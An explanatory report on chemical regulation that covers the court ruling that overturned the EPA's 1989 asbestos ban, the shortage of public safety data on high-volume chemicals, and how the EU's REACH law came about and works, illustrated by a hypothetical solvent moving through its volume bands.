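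The ban could lead to deaths if the replacements for asbestos were dangerous. The judges wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. The EPA had decided to act on a known hazard without first measuring the risk of every replacement. The judges held that it therefore could not show that the ban would make anyone safer.

The court required the EPA to weigh the danger of a likely substitute against the danger of asbestos once an opponent of the ban had produced credible evidence that the substitute was dangerous. The agency did not have to find and test every possible substitute. The companies therefore had a modest burden of producing evidence, while the EPA kept the burden of proof and could lose by leaving their evidence unanswered.

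The EPA tried to shift that burden through the waiver provision. It argued that it could ban products with no substitute because companies would invent one, and those that failed could apply for a waiver to keep selling their products. The judges rejected this argument because a company seeking a waiver would have to convince the EPA that its product should stay on sale, whereas the Act required the EPA to prove that it should not.

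Doubts about the safety of substitutes weighed heavily in the court's decision on asbestos brakes. The judges called the EPA's work on brakes its most impressive, and said they would have been tempted to uphold the ban if the companies had disputed only its figures. But a study the EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers found that substitutes for replacement brakes might not be safe. One of its authors testified that deaths from skidding would outnumber the cancers avoided. The EPA replied that the government would soon regulate the new brakes, but the judges thought the problem might be technical, because older cars had braking systems designed for asbestos.

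Rothschild thinks the judges gave too much credit to the industry's claims. The EPA had found insufficient evidence that the substitute materials caused cancer, and drivers in Europe already used asbestos-free brakes. This is a fair criticism of how the judges treated the science, but it is less persuasive on replacement brakes, because the warning about them came from the EPA's own study.

The easiest part of the rule to defend was the ban on asbestos brakes in new cars, which the judges thought appeared reasonable and might have survived if the EPA had first considered milder measures. It was also the least needed part, because manufacturers had already fitted asbestos-free disc brakes to nearly all new vehicles.

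### One product worked through: cement pipe

Asbestos-cement pipe carries water and sewage, and buyers valued its strength and resistance to corrosion. The EPA estimated that banning it would save three lives over 13 years and cost $128 million if substitutes were cheap or $227 million if they were not.

The pipe makers said the agency had assumed workers were exposed for much longer than they really were, and the EPA largely conceded this in court. It kept its total anyway, arguing that it had probably also underestimated exposure because contractors seldom obeyed OSHA's rules. The judges refused to accept that one error could excuse another, and told the EPA to assume that the government would make reasonable efforts to enforce its own regulations.

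The likely replacements for asbestos pipe were ductile iron pipe and pipe made of PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. The EPA acknowledged that making either kind of pipe might cause about as many cancers as making asbestos pipe. It said that the figure for iron was probably too high, but offered no data to support this. In a separate proceeding, it had estimated that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year, or 260 over the 13 years.

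The judges misleadingly compared the 260 deaths with the three that the ban would prevent. The estimate covered emissions from PVC plants generally, while the ban would have added only those from making the extra PVC needed to replace asbestos pipe. Stricter controls on the plants might also have cut the 20 deaths a year to one. Still, the EPA was responsible for calculating the extra deaths, and it had not done so.

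A better analysis would probably not have justified this part of the rule. At $3.7 million per life, the middle of the range in the EPA's guidelines, the ban would have needed to save between 35 and 61 people to cover its cost. At the top of the range, $7 million, it would have needed to save 18 to 32. (Adjusting these 1982 values for inflation would lower the thresholds a little.) Counting lives saved after 2000 would have raised the total, but the EPA expected the ban to save only about one every four years. The agency also conceded that there was no evidence of harm from swallowing asbestos, which ruled out a large benefit to people who drank water from the pipes.

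### What survived

The court vacated the rule and returned it to the EPA, but it rejected many of the industry's arguments. It upheld the agency's decisions to treat all types and lengths of asbestos fiber as similarly dangerous and to use TSCA because no other agency could deal with asbestos from manufacture to disposal. It also held that Canadian companies and unions had no right to sue, because TSCA concerned only effects within the United States.

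The court also let the EPA ban products that were no longer made and future uses not yet invented. In November 1991 it clarified that the ban on discontinued products covered only those already out of production on July 12, 1989, when the EPA issued the rule. A company that had stopped making a product because of the ban could start again.

According to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, flooring felt, rollboard, corrugated paper, commercial paper, specialty paper and any new use of asbestos remained illegal. Asbestos floor tile, roofing felt, pipeline wrap and cement products were legal again. Companies that later stopped selling these products were free to resume until the EPA restricted this in a 2019 rule.

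### Could the EPA have repaired its case?

Within days of the ruling, environmental groups said it proved TSCA inadequate (Nakayama 1992). The opinion gives this reading some support, because the judges wrote that a ban could not stand if "any other regulation" would achieve an acceptable level of risk. Nakayama warned that a strict reading of this test would let companies defeat any rule by proposing a slightly narrower one.

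*When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* explains that the EPA had considered 39 asbestos products and could estimate the cost of a ban and the cancers it would prevent for 31 of them. Comparing each of those 31 bans with only three milder measures would have added 93 analyses to the agency's work.

E. Donald Elliott, the EPA's general counsel at the time, agreed that the test, read literally, was impossible to meet. But he thought the judges only wanted some evidence that the agency had considered milder measures and had a rational basis for rejecting them. He believed that the industry's lawyers had argued the case better than the EPA's, and he urged staff to consider issuing the ban again. The EPA was already supposed to consider alternatives under its own guidelines, and Rothschild notes that agencies typically examine three or four, not every conceivable one.

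Rothschild also argues that the EPA could have shown that the ban's benefits exceeded its costs. She starts with the 2,279 prevented deaths in the draft rules of 1984, which covered only some groups of workers and two diseases. Adding other diseases and 1,750 deaths among city residents brings the total to about 4,400. She values each at $3.7 million and discounts the total at 3 percent, which gives benefits of nearly $7.5 billion against costs of $5.8 billion. At the 10 percent rate that OMB wanted, the benefits fall to $1.4 billion and the costs to $1.9 billion, so the ban narrowly fails. For the final rule, the 202 deaths come to about $330 million, compared with costs of about $450 million. Rothschild thinks the EPA could have closed this gap by counting deaths among other exposed people.

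She is right that the EPA left out deaths it could have counted. But her figure for city residents is based on the lifetime risk of breathing asbestos in urban air. Some of that asbestos came from buildings and products already in use, so her figure includes deaths that a ban on new products could not have prevented.

Her recalculation also covers the rule as a whole, whereas the court judged each product separately. A large net benefit from banning asbestos in brakes could not have justified the ban on pipe or shingles. The judges also said they were most concerned by the EPA's failure to evaluate milder measures, which a higher count of deaths would not have fixed.

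The EPA could probably have defended a narrower rule if it had included a written comparison of milder measures for each product. The ban on new-car brakes would have been the strongest part of that rule. The near-total ban the EPA wanted would have been much harder to defend. The Act did make broad bans very difficult, as the common reading holds, but one failed attempt with obvious gaps in the analysis does not show that section 6 was unusable.

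### Why the EPA did not try again

The EPA asked all the Fifth Circuit's judges to rehear the case, and the court refused in November 1991. The EPA could then have sought Supreme Court review, but this required a request to the Department of Justice. Charles Elkins, a former director of the EPA's toxics office, recalled that he could not persuade Linda Fisher, the assistant administrator, to make that request. By his account, she thought the agency was regulating more than the size of the risk justified.

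Fisher told Congress in 1992 that the ban was "not a dead issue". But the EPA went back to seeking voluntary agreements, and by 1994 its officials were telling Congress that the ruling had made bans practically impossible. In March of that year, however, Fisher's successor, Lynn Goldman, wrote to the asbestos trade association that the ruling cast no doubt on the scientific basis for phasing out asbestos, and suggested that the agency could still reissue the rule.

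Rothschild attributes the retreat mainly to politics and demoralization. Mark Greenwood, an EPA lawyer who later ran the toxics office, remembered colleagues who "really weren't the same" after losing almost ten years' work. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* also blames the political mood of the 1990s, when industry groups were campaigning against regulation. The staff's recollections call for some caution, because interviewers recorded them in 2010 from people who had reason to believe their work could have been saved. The EPA also had less to gain from trying again, because manufacturers were already abandoning asbestos in many products.

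The EPA never returned with a better analysis, so no court had to decide how strictly the "least burdensome" test would apply to a stronger one. Another circuit might have interpreted the test more leniently, but the companies could have sued in the Fifth Circuit again.

### Every chemical restricted under section 6, 1976 to 2016

GAO's 2005 report counted five existing chemicals, or groups of chemicals, that the EPA had restricted under section 6 since 1976. The EPA restricted no others under that section before Congress amended the Act in 2016.

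| Substance | Year of rule | What the EPA restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer | 1978 | Use as a propellant in most aerosol cans |
| PCBs, used as insulating fluids in electrical equipment | 1979 | Manufacture and most uses |
| Dioxin | 1980 | Disposal of certain contaminated wastes |
| Asbestos | 1989 | Most products, until the court vacated most of the rule |
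| Hexavalent chromium | 1990 | Use in water treatment for the cooling towers of air-conditioning systems |

The list overstates what the EPA achieved by proving unreasonable risk, because Congress had ordered the phase-out of PCBs in the Act itself. For chlorofluorocarbons, dioxin and hexavalent chromium, the EPA restricted one use or one kind of waste. Asbestos was the only substance the EPA tried on its own initiative to remove from nearly every product. In 2016 Congress repealed the "least burdensome" requirement, and in 2024 the EPA issued a new ban on the type of asbestos still in use.

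## Missing safety data and the making of REACH, 1991 to 2006

When the Fifth Circuit overturned the US asbestos ban in 1991, European law did not make companies test existing chemicals either. In both places, these chemicals stayed on sale while public authorities looked for evidence against them. Over the next decade, US and European surveys found little public safety information about even the most heavily used chemicals, and European lawmakers decided to make companies supply it.

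### The European rules before REACH

The European Community, the EU's forerunner, passed its first chemicals law in 1967. According to *European Experience in Chemicals Management*, the Community introduced a notification scheme for new substances in 1981 and began assessing existing ones about ten years later.

The notification scheme was stricter than section 5 of TSCA, which let a company file a notice without any test data. A European company had to run tests once it sold more than 10 kilograms of a new substance a year. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper that led to REACH, describes how the requirements rose with volume and proposes a single system for all substances:

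| Sold per company per year | New substances, old rules | Existing substances, old rules | White Paper's plan for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg to 1 tonne | Mainly tests for immediate harm | No general duty to test | No tests |
| 1 to 10 tonnes | "Base set" of standard tests, about €85,000 | No general duty to test | Mostly laboratory tests without live animals |
| 10 to 100 tonnes | Base set, with possible additions | No general duty to test | Base set |
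| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | Tests for long-term effects, about €250,000 | No general duty to test | Long-term tests chosen for the substance |
| Over 1,000 tonnes | Further long-term tests, about €325,000 | No general duty to test | Further long-term tests chosen for the substance |

Existing substances were the 100,106 that companies had declared to be on the market by September 1981, and they made up more than 99 percent of the volume on sale. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 793/93* (1993) set up a program to evaluate them. IEEP's *Historical Legislation* (2014), a guide to superseded rules, explains that manufacturers had until June 1994 to hand over the data they already held on high-volume substances, but did not need to run new animal tests. National authorities then assessed the substances that governments had chosen as priorities.

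By 2001 the authorities were working on about 140 substances and had finished only a few assessments. Even if they had finished all 140 in those eight years, assessing the 30,000 or so existing substances sold in quantities above one tonne would have taken another 1,700 years at the same pace. Most would not have needed such a thorough assessment, but nobody could tell which ones did.

The program had the same flaw as section 4 of TSCA. Authorities could demand new tests only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk, which the Commission admitted was "almost impossible" without test results. They also struggled to learn what people used a substance for, because the law required information from manufacturers and importers but not from the companies that bought the substance.

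These rules protected old chemicals from new competitors. A company that invented a solvent and sold one tonne a year at €10 a kilogram would have annual sales of €10,000, so the base set would cost more than eight years of sales. A rival could sell 1,000 tonnes a year of an untested solvent from the 1970s at the same price, for €10 million, and pay for no tests. The Commission acknowledged that the notification system had hindered the development of new and often safer chemicals. The whole system rested on the distinction between new and existing substances, but when inspectors checked 1,400 substances at 178 companies, the companies could not say which category about 30 percent of the substances belonged to.

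Systematic testing had identified about 70 percent of new substances as dangerous, which was the best available clue to what tests on existing ones might find. But "dangerous" meant only that a substance had a hazardous property, which could be as minor as skin irritation. The share that posed a serious risk in ordinary use was certainly lower, but the test results could not show by how much.

### Counting the missing data

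In the early 1980s, the US National Research Council found that 78 percent of the most commonly produced industrial chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity tests, according to *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*. In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* reported that only 29 percent of a sample of 100 high-volume chemicals met minimum data requirements. The EPA's own check the following year carried more weight with industry because the Environmental Defense Fund is a US advocacy group.

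The EPA searched for public test results on about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It looked for six basic kinds of data: short-term toxicity, long-term toxicity, effects on reproduction and development, mutations, harm to wildlife, and what becomes of the chemical in the environment. It found a full set for 7 percent of the chemicals, a partial set for 50 percent and nothing for 43 percent. Of the 830 companies that made these chemicals, only 21 had complete data for all their products. A full set of tests cost about $200,000 per chemical, so testing all 2,800 from scratch would have cost about $560 million.

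In 1999 the European Chemicals Bureau, the Commission's technical office for chemicals, published a similar survey of roughly 2,500 substances that companies sold in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year. It found the full base set of data for 14 percent of them, some of the data for 65 percent and none for 21 percent. The Bureau's researchers said this was more than most earlier studies had found. The base set differed from the EPA's six subjects, so the results of the two surveys cannot be compared directly.

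Both surveys counted only public data. Chemicals with only unpublished studies counted as untested, so the figures overstated how much testing remained to be done, but they fairly measured what a regulator or customer could find out.

### The voluntary program in the United States

The EPA would have had to make a separate case for each chemical to order the missing tests under section 4, so in October 1998 it asked the heads of more than 900 companies to volunteer. Vice President Al Gore announced the program, the High Production Volume Challenge, in which a company would "sponsor" a chemical by promising to publish the basic data on it and to run any missing tests by 2004. The Environmental Defense Fund and two industry associations were partners.

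Companies had until December 1999 to sign up, after which the EPA said it would require testing of any chemicals that nobody had sponsored. More than 190 companies soon signed up to sponsor over 1,100 chemicals. In the Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*, the group's lawyer Karen Florini called these pledges "nearly 20 years' worth of progress" at the earlier pace.

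By June 2007 companies had sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals, according to the EPA's *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks*. That is more than ten times the number for which the agency had used its power to require tests in its first quarter-century. But sponsors had only promised to provide data, and many were late. Data were still missing more than two and a half years after the 2004 deadline, when the Environmental Defense Fund published its final assessment, *High Hopes Low Marks*. The EPA had little recourse against companies that sent data late or did the work badly, because they had no legal duty that it could enforce. *The Matthew effect* describes the effort as derailed by delayed, incomplete and poor-quality submissions.

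Some chemicals had no sponsor. In 2004 Environmental Defense reviewed 532 of them and judged that 156 were true orphans, while 266 had probably fallen below the volume threshold. The EPA was slow to carry out its threat to order tests, and from 2009 to 2013 it ordered them for only 34 chemicals.

The program made basic hazard data available on about two thousand chemicals, far more than any earlier American effort. The data did not cover cancer or how people were exposed to the chemicals. Test results alone did not clear or restrict a chemical, and the EPA still had to meet the standard in section 6 before it could act.

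### What DuPont knew about PFOA

A company might also keep a worrying result to itself. Section 8(e) of TSCA forbade this by requiring companies to tell the EPA immediately if they obtained information indicating a substantial risk, but each company initially decided whether its own information qualified.

DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 the company found the chemical in the blood of pregnant workers, at least one of whom had passed it to her fetus. A few years later it detected PFOA in public water supplies near the plant. By 1991 it knew that local water contained more PFOA than its own guidelines treated as harmless to the community. The EPA said that DuPont had not reported any of this as the law required.

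The agency learned of it through a lawsuit. Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle had died near a DuPont landfill, obtained company documents and sent them to the EPA in 2001. The EPA filed complaints in 2004. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental law. DuPont admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently.

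That defence had some basis, because finding a chemical in blood proves exposure but not harm. It also shows how much a duty to report depends on the judgment of the reporting company. The EPA could have weighed the blood results against animal studies, but it could not ask for results it did not know existed. A rule like REACH's, which requires a full dossier on every substance, would have left DuPont less room to decide what to report, but it would still have relied on DuPont to fill in the dossier honestly.

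### The White Paper and its critics

European environment ministers asked for a review of the chemicals laws in April 1998. The Commission published its White Paper in February 2001. Applegate reads it as an extended critique of TSCA, although it was formally a review of the EU's own laws. Under its proposals, companies would have to register every substance sold in quantities above one tonne a year and supply test data on it, with deadlines running to 2012. They would also have to assess the risks, which had been the authorities' job.

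For most substances, the Commission proposed to make companies produce the data, but authorities would still have to justify a ban. For substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer, it proposed to move the burden of proof to companies. A company would need permission for each use, and would have to show that the risk was negligible or that the benefits made it acceptable. Laurence Frost, a journalist who covered the plan, reported a call for "a reversal of the burden of proof" and wrote that the policy envisaged exactly that, but this was true only for substances of very high concern.

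The Commission expected the tests on existing substances to cost €2.1 billion over eleven years, or an average of €70,000 per substance. This was less than the price of a base set because about 20,000 of the 30,000 substances were in the band between 1 and 10 tonnes, where the plan required only cheap tests. The Commission compared the total with the €29 billion a year that allergies were thought to cost Europe. Preventing less than 1 percent of that cost each year over the same period would have paid for the tests. But the Commission did not know what share of allergies industrial chemicals caused, or how many cases better data would prevent, so it could not show that the tests would prevent that much.

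CEFIC, the European chemical industry's trade association, accepted the white paper's goals but not its method. In *CEFIC supports objectives of the white paper on the EU Chemicals Policy*, it predicted more bureaucracy and more animal tests. Later official estimates put the number of test animals at about 240,000 a year, or 2 to 3 percent of the number European laboratories already used. Greenpeace International welcomed a single system for old and new chemicals but thought the plan would fail to ensure a high level of protection.

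Some of the sharpest criticism came from the German government's consumer health institute, which later became the BfR. It objected that control of new chemicals had "more or less been abandoned", since the plan raised the testing threshold from 10 kilograms to a tonne. The Commission wanted to free officials to deal with the untested chemicals that made up most of the market and to make small-scale innovation cheaper, but the change relaxed the one part of the old system that had produced reliable data.

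The European Parliament wanted a stricter law. The committee that prepared its position asked for substances of very high concern to be removed unless their use was essential and no safer alternative existed. The European Parliament's *Human health, environment, sustainable development* (2001) records that members approved the committee's report by 242 votes to 196, with 35 abstentions.

### Opposition and cost forecasts

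American companies would have to meet the same requirements to sell in Europe. An issue paper on the *EU White Paper*, later posted by a US congressional committee, warned of a "major impact" on American chemical exporters and on firms that sold finished goods containing chemicals. A 2004 report by Representative Henry Waxman's staff described how Bush administration officials had worked with chemical companies to lobby European governments, and how the State Department had told its embassies to argue that the plan was costly, burdensome and complex. On trade, the Commission argued that the law would not discriminate because importers and European producers would face the same duties and costs.

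In Europe the most alarming forecast came from the German industry federation, which commissioned a study from the consultants Arthur D. Little in 2002. The study projected that Germany would lose 150,000 jobs in the mildest case, and 2.35 million jobs and 6.4 percent of its economic output in the worst. The Commission's figures were much lower, partly because they counted the direct cost of tests and registration. The German study tried to estimate what would happen if chemicals disappeared from the market and the factories that depended on them cut production or moved abroad. That was a real possibility, but the range between the mildest and worst cases shows how heavily the result depended on assumptions. Economists at Tufts University, working for the Nordic governments, rejected the study's method and estimated a total cost of €3.5 billion over eleven years.

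In May 2003 the Commission published a draft law online and received more than 6,000 comments. In September the leaders of Germany, France and Britain jointly wrote to ask the Commission's president to protect the industry's competitiveness. The formal proposal followed on October 29, 2003. The Commission estimated that changes since the draft had cut the direct cost by 82 percent, to €2.3 billion over eleven years. The yearly cost was about 0.05 percent of the European industry's 1998 output. With the costs to companies that used chemicals, the total was between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion. The Commission put the possible health benefits at around €50 billion over thirty years, a figure it described as illustrative.

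The Commission achieved much of the saving by exempting polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, from registration and by requiring a full safety assessment only above 10 tonnes.

### Low-volume substances and the final vote

Companies selling less than 10 tonnes of a substance had the strongest case for relief, because they had to spread the cost of testing over small sales. A 2005 study that industry commissioned from KPMG found limited evidence that companies would withdraw high-volume substances, and concluded that substances below 100 tonnes were the most vulnerable. These findings cast doubt on the German study's worst forecasts but supported the demand for lighter rules for low-volume substances.

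In November 2005 the Parliament passed the bill at first reading after its Socialist rapporteur, Guido Sacconi, and the German conservative Hartmut Nassauer agreed to cut the data requirements for low-volume substances. Governments accepted a similar compromise. For most existing substances between 1 and 10 tonnes, companies would have to supply data on physical and chemical properties and any other data they already had. They would have to run basic health tests only if there were signs that the substance was especially hazardous, or that it was both hazardous and widely used. This brought back a milder form of the old trap, since there are few such signs for an untested substance. However, companies would also have to consider predictions from its molecular structure.

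The last dispute concerned substances of very high concern. The Parliament wanted companies to replace them wherever a safer alternative existed. Governments wanted to allow continued use of some of these substances if companies controlled the risk adequately. The final text largely followed the governments' position but also required companies to plan for substitution. The Parliament approved the text on December 13, 2006, by 529 votes to 98, and the governments adopted it five days later.

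Sachs (2009), in *Jumping the Pond*, wrote that no major chemicals law anywhere had previously put the burden of proof on manufacturers instead of the authorities. The concession on low volumes limited the effect of this change. *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* examined more than 20,000 substances that companies had since registered. Of these, 19 percent had data on every area of health concern, while for 62 percent the information covered only short-term exposure, allergic sensitization and genetic damage.

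## What REACH requires of companies and of authorities

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, entered into force in June 2007 and created the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki to run the system. The European Commission has amended the annexes dozens of times, but the main procedures are still those of 2006. In April 2026 the Commission abandoned a broader revision it had announced in 2020, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

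Article 1(3) of REACH makes manufacturers, importers and downstream users responsible for ensuring that the substances they make, sell or use do not harm people or the environment. A downstream user is a company that uses a chemical in its business, such as a paint maker or a metal workshop. The article also bases the law on the precautionary principle, which holds that authorities may act against a serious danger before they have full proof of it. Article 1(3) goes further than section 2(b) of TSCA, which made companies responsible only for data. But read alone, neither provision specifies what a company must show, or to whom.

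Article 5 of REACH, headed "No data, no market", bars companies from making a substance in the EU or selling it there until they have registered it. Article 6 requires registration from any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year.

The rule requires less than its heading implies. A company registers a substance by sending ECHA a file on it. The company does not have to persuade ECHA that the substance is safe, and ECHA does not approve the substance. As the White Paper proposed, companies must produce the data, but they bear the burden of proof only in the authorisation procedure, which covers a short list of very hazardous substances.

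Some substances need no registration, including polymers, ingredients of medicines and food, and substances that lawmakers consider to pose minimal risk. For others, the requirements are lighter. A company that makes a chemical only to convert it into another one can register it with whatever data it already has, if it keeps the chemical rigorously contained throughout.

### The dossier and the four volume bands

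A registration dossier identifies the company and the substance, describes how the company makes it and what people use it for, and gives its hazard classification and advice on safe use. It also summarizes studies of the substance's properties. Annexes VII to X of the regulation set the minimum studies for each band of yearly volume per company, and a company in a higher band must also meet the requirements of every band below it.

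| Company's volume per year | Annex added | Main health data added | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 tonnes | VII | Mutations in bacteria, skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, poisoning by a single dose | Basic information on exposure |
| 10 to 100 tonnes | VIII | Repeated doses over 28 days, a first screen for effects on reproduction | Chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | IX | Repeated doses over 90 days, effects on the unborn | ECHA must approve the tests in advance |
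| 1,000 tonnes or more | X | Fuller studies of reproduction and, in some cases, cancer | ECHA must approve the tests in advance |

The annexes also require physical and chemical data, such as boiling point and vapour pressure, and tests on aquatic life. Most existing substances in the lowest band need only the physical and chemical data, because of the concession lawmakers made in 2005 and 2006.

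These are minimum requirements. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) states that companies must submit all the relevant information they hold. A company that has a cancer study must therefore include it even at one tonne a year, a volume at which the law does not require companies to conduct one. This duty is broader than DuPont's under TSCA, which covered only information indicating a substantial risk, but companies must still judge what is relevant.

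REACH uses tonnage as a rough guide to exposure. Officials can check tonnage easily, and using it puts the heaviest testing costs on the companies with the most sales to pay for them. But half a tonne of an ingredient in a skin cream may reach more people than 1,000 tonnes of a chemical inside sealed equipment. The tonnage bands apply to each company separately. If ten companies each sell 90 tonnes of a substance, there are 900 tonnes on the market, but none of them has to propose the tests in Annex IX.

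### One solvent from half a tonne to 1,200 tonnes

Suppose a company in Lyon invents a degreasing solvent, solvent X, after REACH takes effect, and sales of the solvent grow.

**At half a tonne**, the company does not have to register solvent X. If it knows that the solvent meets the criteria for a hazardous substance, it must give its customers a safety data sheet, which describes the dangers, first aid and protective measures. But at this volume REACH does not require the tests that might reveal a hazard.

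The company now wants two metal workshops to try three tonnes of the solvent in their production lines. That quantity would normally require registration, but Article 9 exempts product and process orientated research and development, meaning pilot-plant or production trials that improve a process or test a product's uses. The exemption lasts five years and has no fixed tonnage limit, but the quantity must be no more than the research needs.

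The company pays ECHA a fee and gives its own identity, the names of the two workshops, and the solvent's identity, estimated quantity and hazard classification, if it has one. It does not have to supply test results. Unless ECHA objects, the trials can begin two weeks later. ECHA may impose conditions, for example that only the workshops' staff handle the solvent, that they do so in a reasonably controlled setting, that none of it reaches the public, and that the company collects what is left over.

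ECHA can extend the exemption by up to five years, or ten for research on medicines and for substances that nobody sells, if the company shows that its research program justifies it. ECHA's *PPORD assessment process* (2022) describes how staff decide on conditions and extensions. Scientific research in laboratories that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year has a wider exemption, which also covers authorisation and restriction, according to ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017).

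The exemption limits who can be exposed instead of requiring data. That is sensible if the company keeps to the limits, because it cannot know whether a product is worth testing fully until customers have tried it. The workshops' employees still work with an untested chemical, and workplace safety law is their main protection.

Before selling four tonnes of solvent X, the company must ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered it, and tell ECHA which new studies it would need. ECHA replies that nobody has. Because solvent X is new, the company must provide all the information listed in Annex VII. It runs the tests, assembles the dossier and pays the fee.

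ECHA then has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete. Under the regulation, this check "shall not include an assessment of the quality or the adequacy of any data". If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline for supplying it and rejects the registration if the company misses the deadline. If the company hears no objection within the three weeks, it can start production. A complete dossier would pass this check even if it contained a badly run study, or one showing that the solvent was highly toxic.

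A company whose sales grow to 30 tonnes takes on new duties when they pass 10 tonnes. It must immediately tell ECHA which additional data it needs, so that ECHA can put it in touch with any other company that has them. It must then add the Annex VIII data to its registration "without undue delay". These rules do not require it to stop selling in the meantime.

The company must now also make the first assessment of the solvent's risk, in a chemical safety report. It assesses the solvent's hazards to health and the environment, its physical hazards, such as flammability, and whether it persists in the environment and builds up in living things. If the company finds a hazard in one of the listed classes, it must estimate exposure for every use it has identified and compare that exposure with the hazard. It then writes exposure scenarios, which describe the conditions under which each use is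 safe, and attaches them to the safety data sheet.

Customers can ask the company to cover their uses. Suppose a chain of garages wants to spray the solvent by hand and the company concludes that this would be unsafe. The company must give the garages and ECHA its reasons in writing. The garages can still spray the solvent, but if they use a tonne or more a year, they generally have to write their own safety report and notify ECHA.

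At 150 tonnes a year, a company must also cover the long-term tests in Annex IX. Because these tests use many animals, the company sends ECHA a proposal for each missing test before running it. ECHA must examine every proposal, though it need not examine every dossier. It publishes proposals that involve vertebrate animals, and anyone with relevant data then has 45 days to submit it. For a new substance, ECHA has 180 days to draft a decision that accepts the test, changes it, adds others or rejects it.

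The company has 30 days to comment on the draft, and national governments then have 30 days to propose changes. If they propose any, ECHA refers the draft within 15 days to a committee of their representatives, which has 60 days to agree unanimously. Together these periods come to more than ten months. If the committee cannot agree, the Commission decides, which adds more time. A 90-day study begins only after the decision, and it takes months to prepare and analyse.

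The company sells solvent X throughout. In the upper tonnage bands, "no data, no market" in practice means that a company may not sell a substance without the short-term data and a plan to obtain the rest. This is a reasonable compromise between delay and safety, but it allows more than 100 tonnes a year of a substance to be in use before anyone knows the effects of 90 days of exposure.

At 1,200 tonnes, the company has passed the 1,000-tonne threshold and goes through the same procedure for Annex X. By then ECHA should hold a much fuller file on solvent X than the EPA has had on most American chemicals, and the company should have paid for it.

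### Sharing data and avoiding animal tests

When a second company wants to sell solvent X, it does not need to repeat the tests. All registrants of a substance normally submit the hazard data together through one of them, called the lead registrant. Each still files its own identity, volume and uses. A company can submit the data separately if a joint submission would be disproportionately expensive, reveal commercial secrets, or commit it to studies it disagrees with. It must explain why, and ECHA gives these separate dossiers priority when choosing which to examine.

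Companies share only the cost of data they need for their own volume. If four companies need a €200,000 study and cannot agree on how to divide the cost, each pays €50,000. A newcomer that cannot agree with an earlier registrant can pay a share of the cost and then ask ECHA for permission to rely on the study. Other registrants can use a study summary for free twelve years after it was submitted. These rules remove one of the disincentives to testing that Wagner described, because competitors generally have to pay for the results.

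The rules on animals are stricter than those on cost. Companies may test vertebrate animals only as a last resort, and no newcomer may repeat a vertebrate study that an earlier registrant submitted. If a company refused to share a vertebrate study on an existing substance, it could not complete its own registration until it shared the study, while its competitors could register without it.

Companies must also look for ways to obtain health data without animal testing. They can use tests on cells, predictions from molecular structure like those the EPA made for new chemicals, or "read-across", which applies the results for one substance to a similar one. They can sometimes omit a longer test by showing that exposure is too low to matter. Annex XI sets conditions for all of these.

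These alternatives reduce animal testing and save money, but their quality depends on the company's reasoning. In the United States officials made the predictions, while under REACH the company makes them. The completeness check does not cover whether the company's justifications are sound, and poor justifications later became one of the main complaints about REACH dossiers.

### The deadlines for existing substances

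Solvent X had to have a registration before its first commercial tonne. For the tens of thousands of substances already on sale, Article 23 gave makers up to 11 years:

| Deadline | Existing substances covered, by volume per company |
|---|---|
| December 1, 2010 | 1,000 tonnes a year or more; 100 tonnes or more if officially classified as very toxic to water life with possible long-term effects; one tonne or more if officially classified as causing cancer, mutations or harm to reproduction |
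| June 1, 2013 | 100 tonnes a year or more |
| June 1, 2018 | One tonne a year or more |

To use these deadlines, a company had to pre-register between June and December 2008 by giving ECHA its contact details, the substance's name, and the expected volume and deadline. It did not have to submit safety data. Companies that began making an existing substance later could still pre-register within six months of starting. Companies that pre-registered the same substance then joined a forum to exchange studies and agree on who would run the missing ones.

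The schedule put large volumes and known dangers first, which made good use of limited laboratories and staff. But a substance could be officially classified as a carcinogen only if someone had already studied it. An untested carcinogen sold at 50 tonnes a year had until 2018 to be registered, while a known one at that volume had until 2010. Companies selling low-volume substances could therefore still benefit from not testing them during the transition, which lasted about a decade. That advantage ended on a fixed date, whereas the TSCA inventory had left untested substances on sale indefinitely.

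### What the authorities check afterwards

ECHA examines the content of a dossier only in a compliance check. The original law required it to check at least 5 percent of the dossiers in each tonnage band. In 2020 the Commission raised the minimum to 20 percent, to be met by the end of 2023 for dossiers at 100 tonnes or more and by the end of 2027 for those below. If ECHA did only the minimum, no authority would examine the data in four out of five dossiers, apart from any testing proposals.

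During a compliance check, ECHA checks whether the studies meet the requirements, whether the reasons for omitting tests are acceptable, and whether the safety report is adequate. If it finds a gap, it has 12 months from the start of the check to draft a decision ordering the company to fill it. The company and national governments can then comment, as they can on testing proposals, and the company can appeal.

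ECHA can order a missing test without any evidence of harm. It only has to show that the annexes require the test and that the company has not supplied it or an acceptable substitute. Regulators in the US and Europe had needed evidence of harm before they could order the tests that might provide it. REACH removed this problem, at least for the tests on the list, by setting the standard data requirements in advance.

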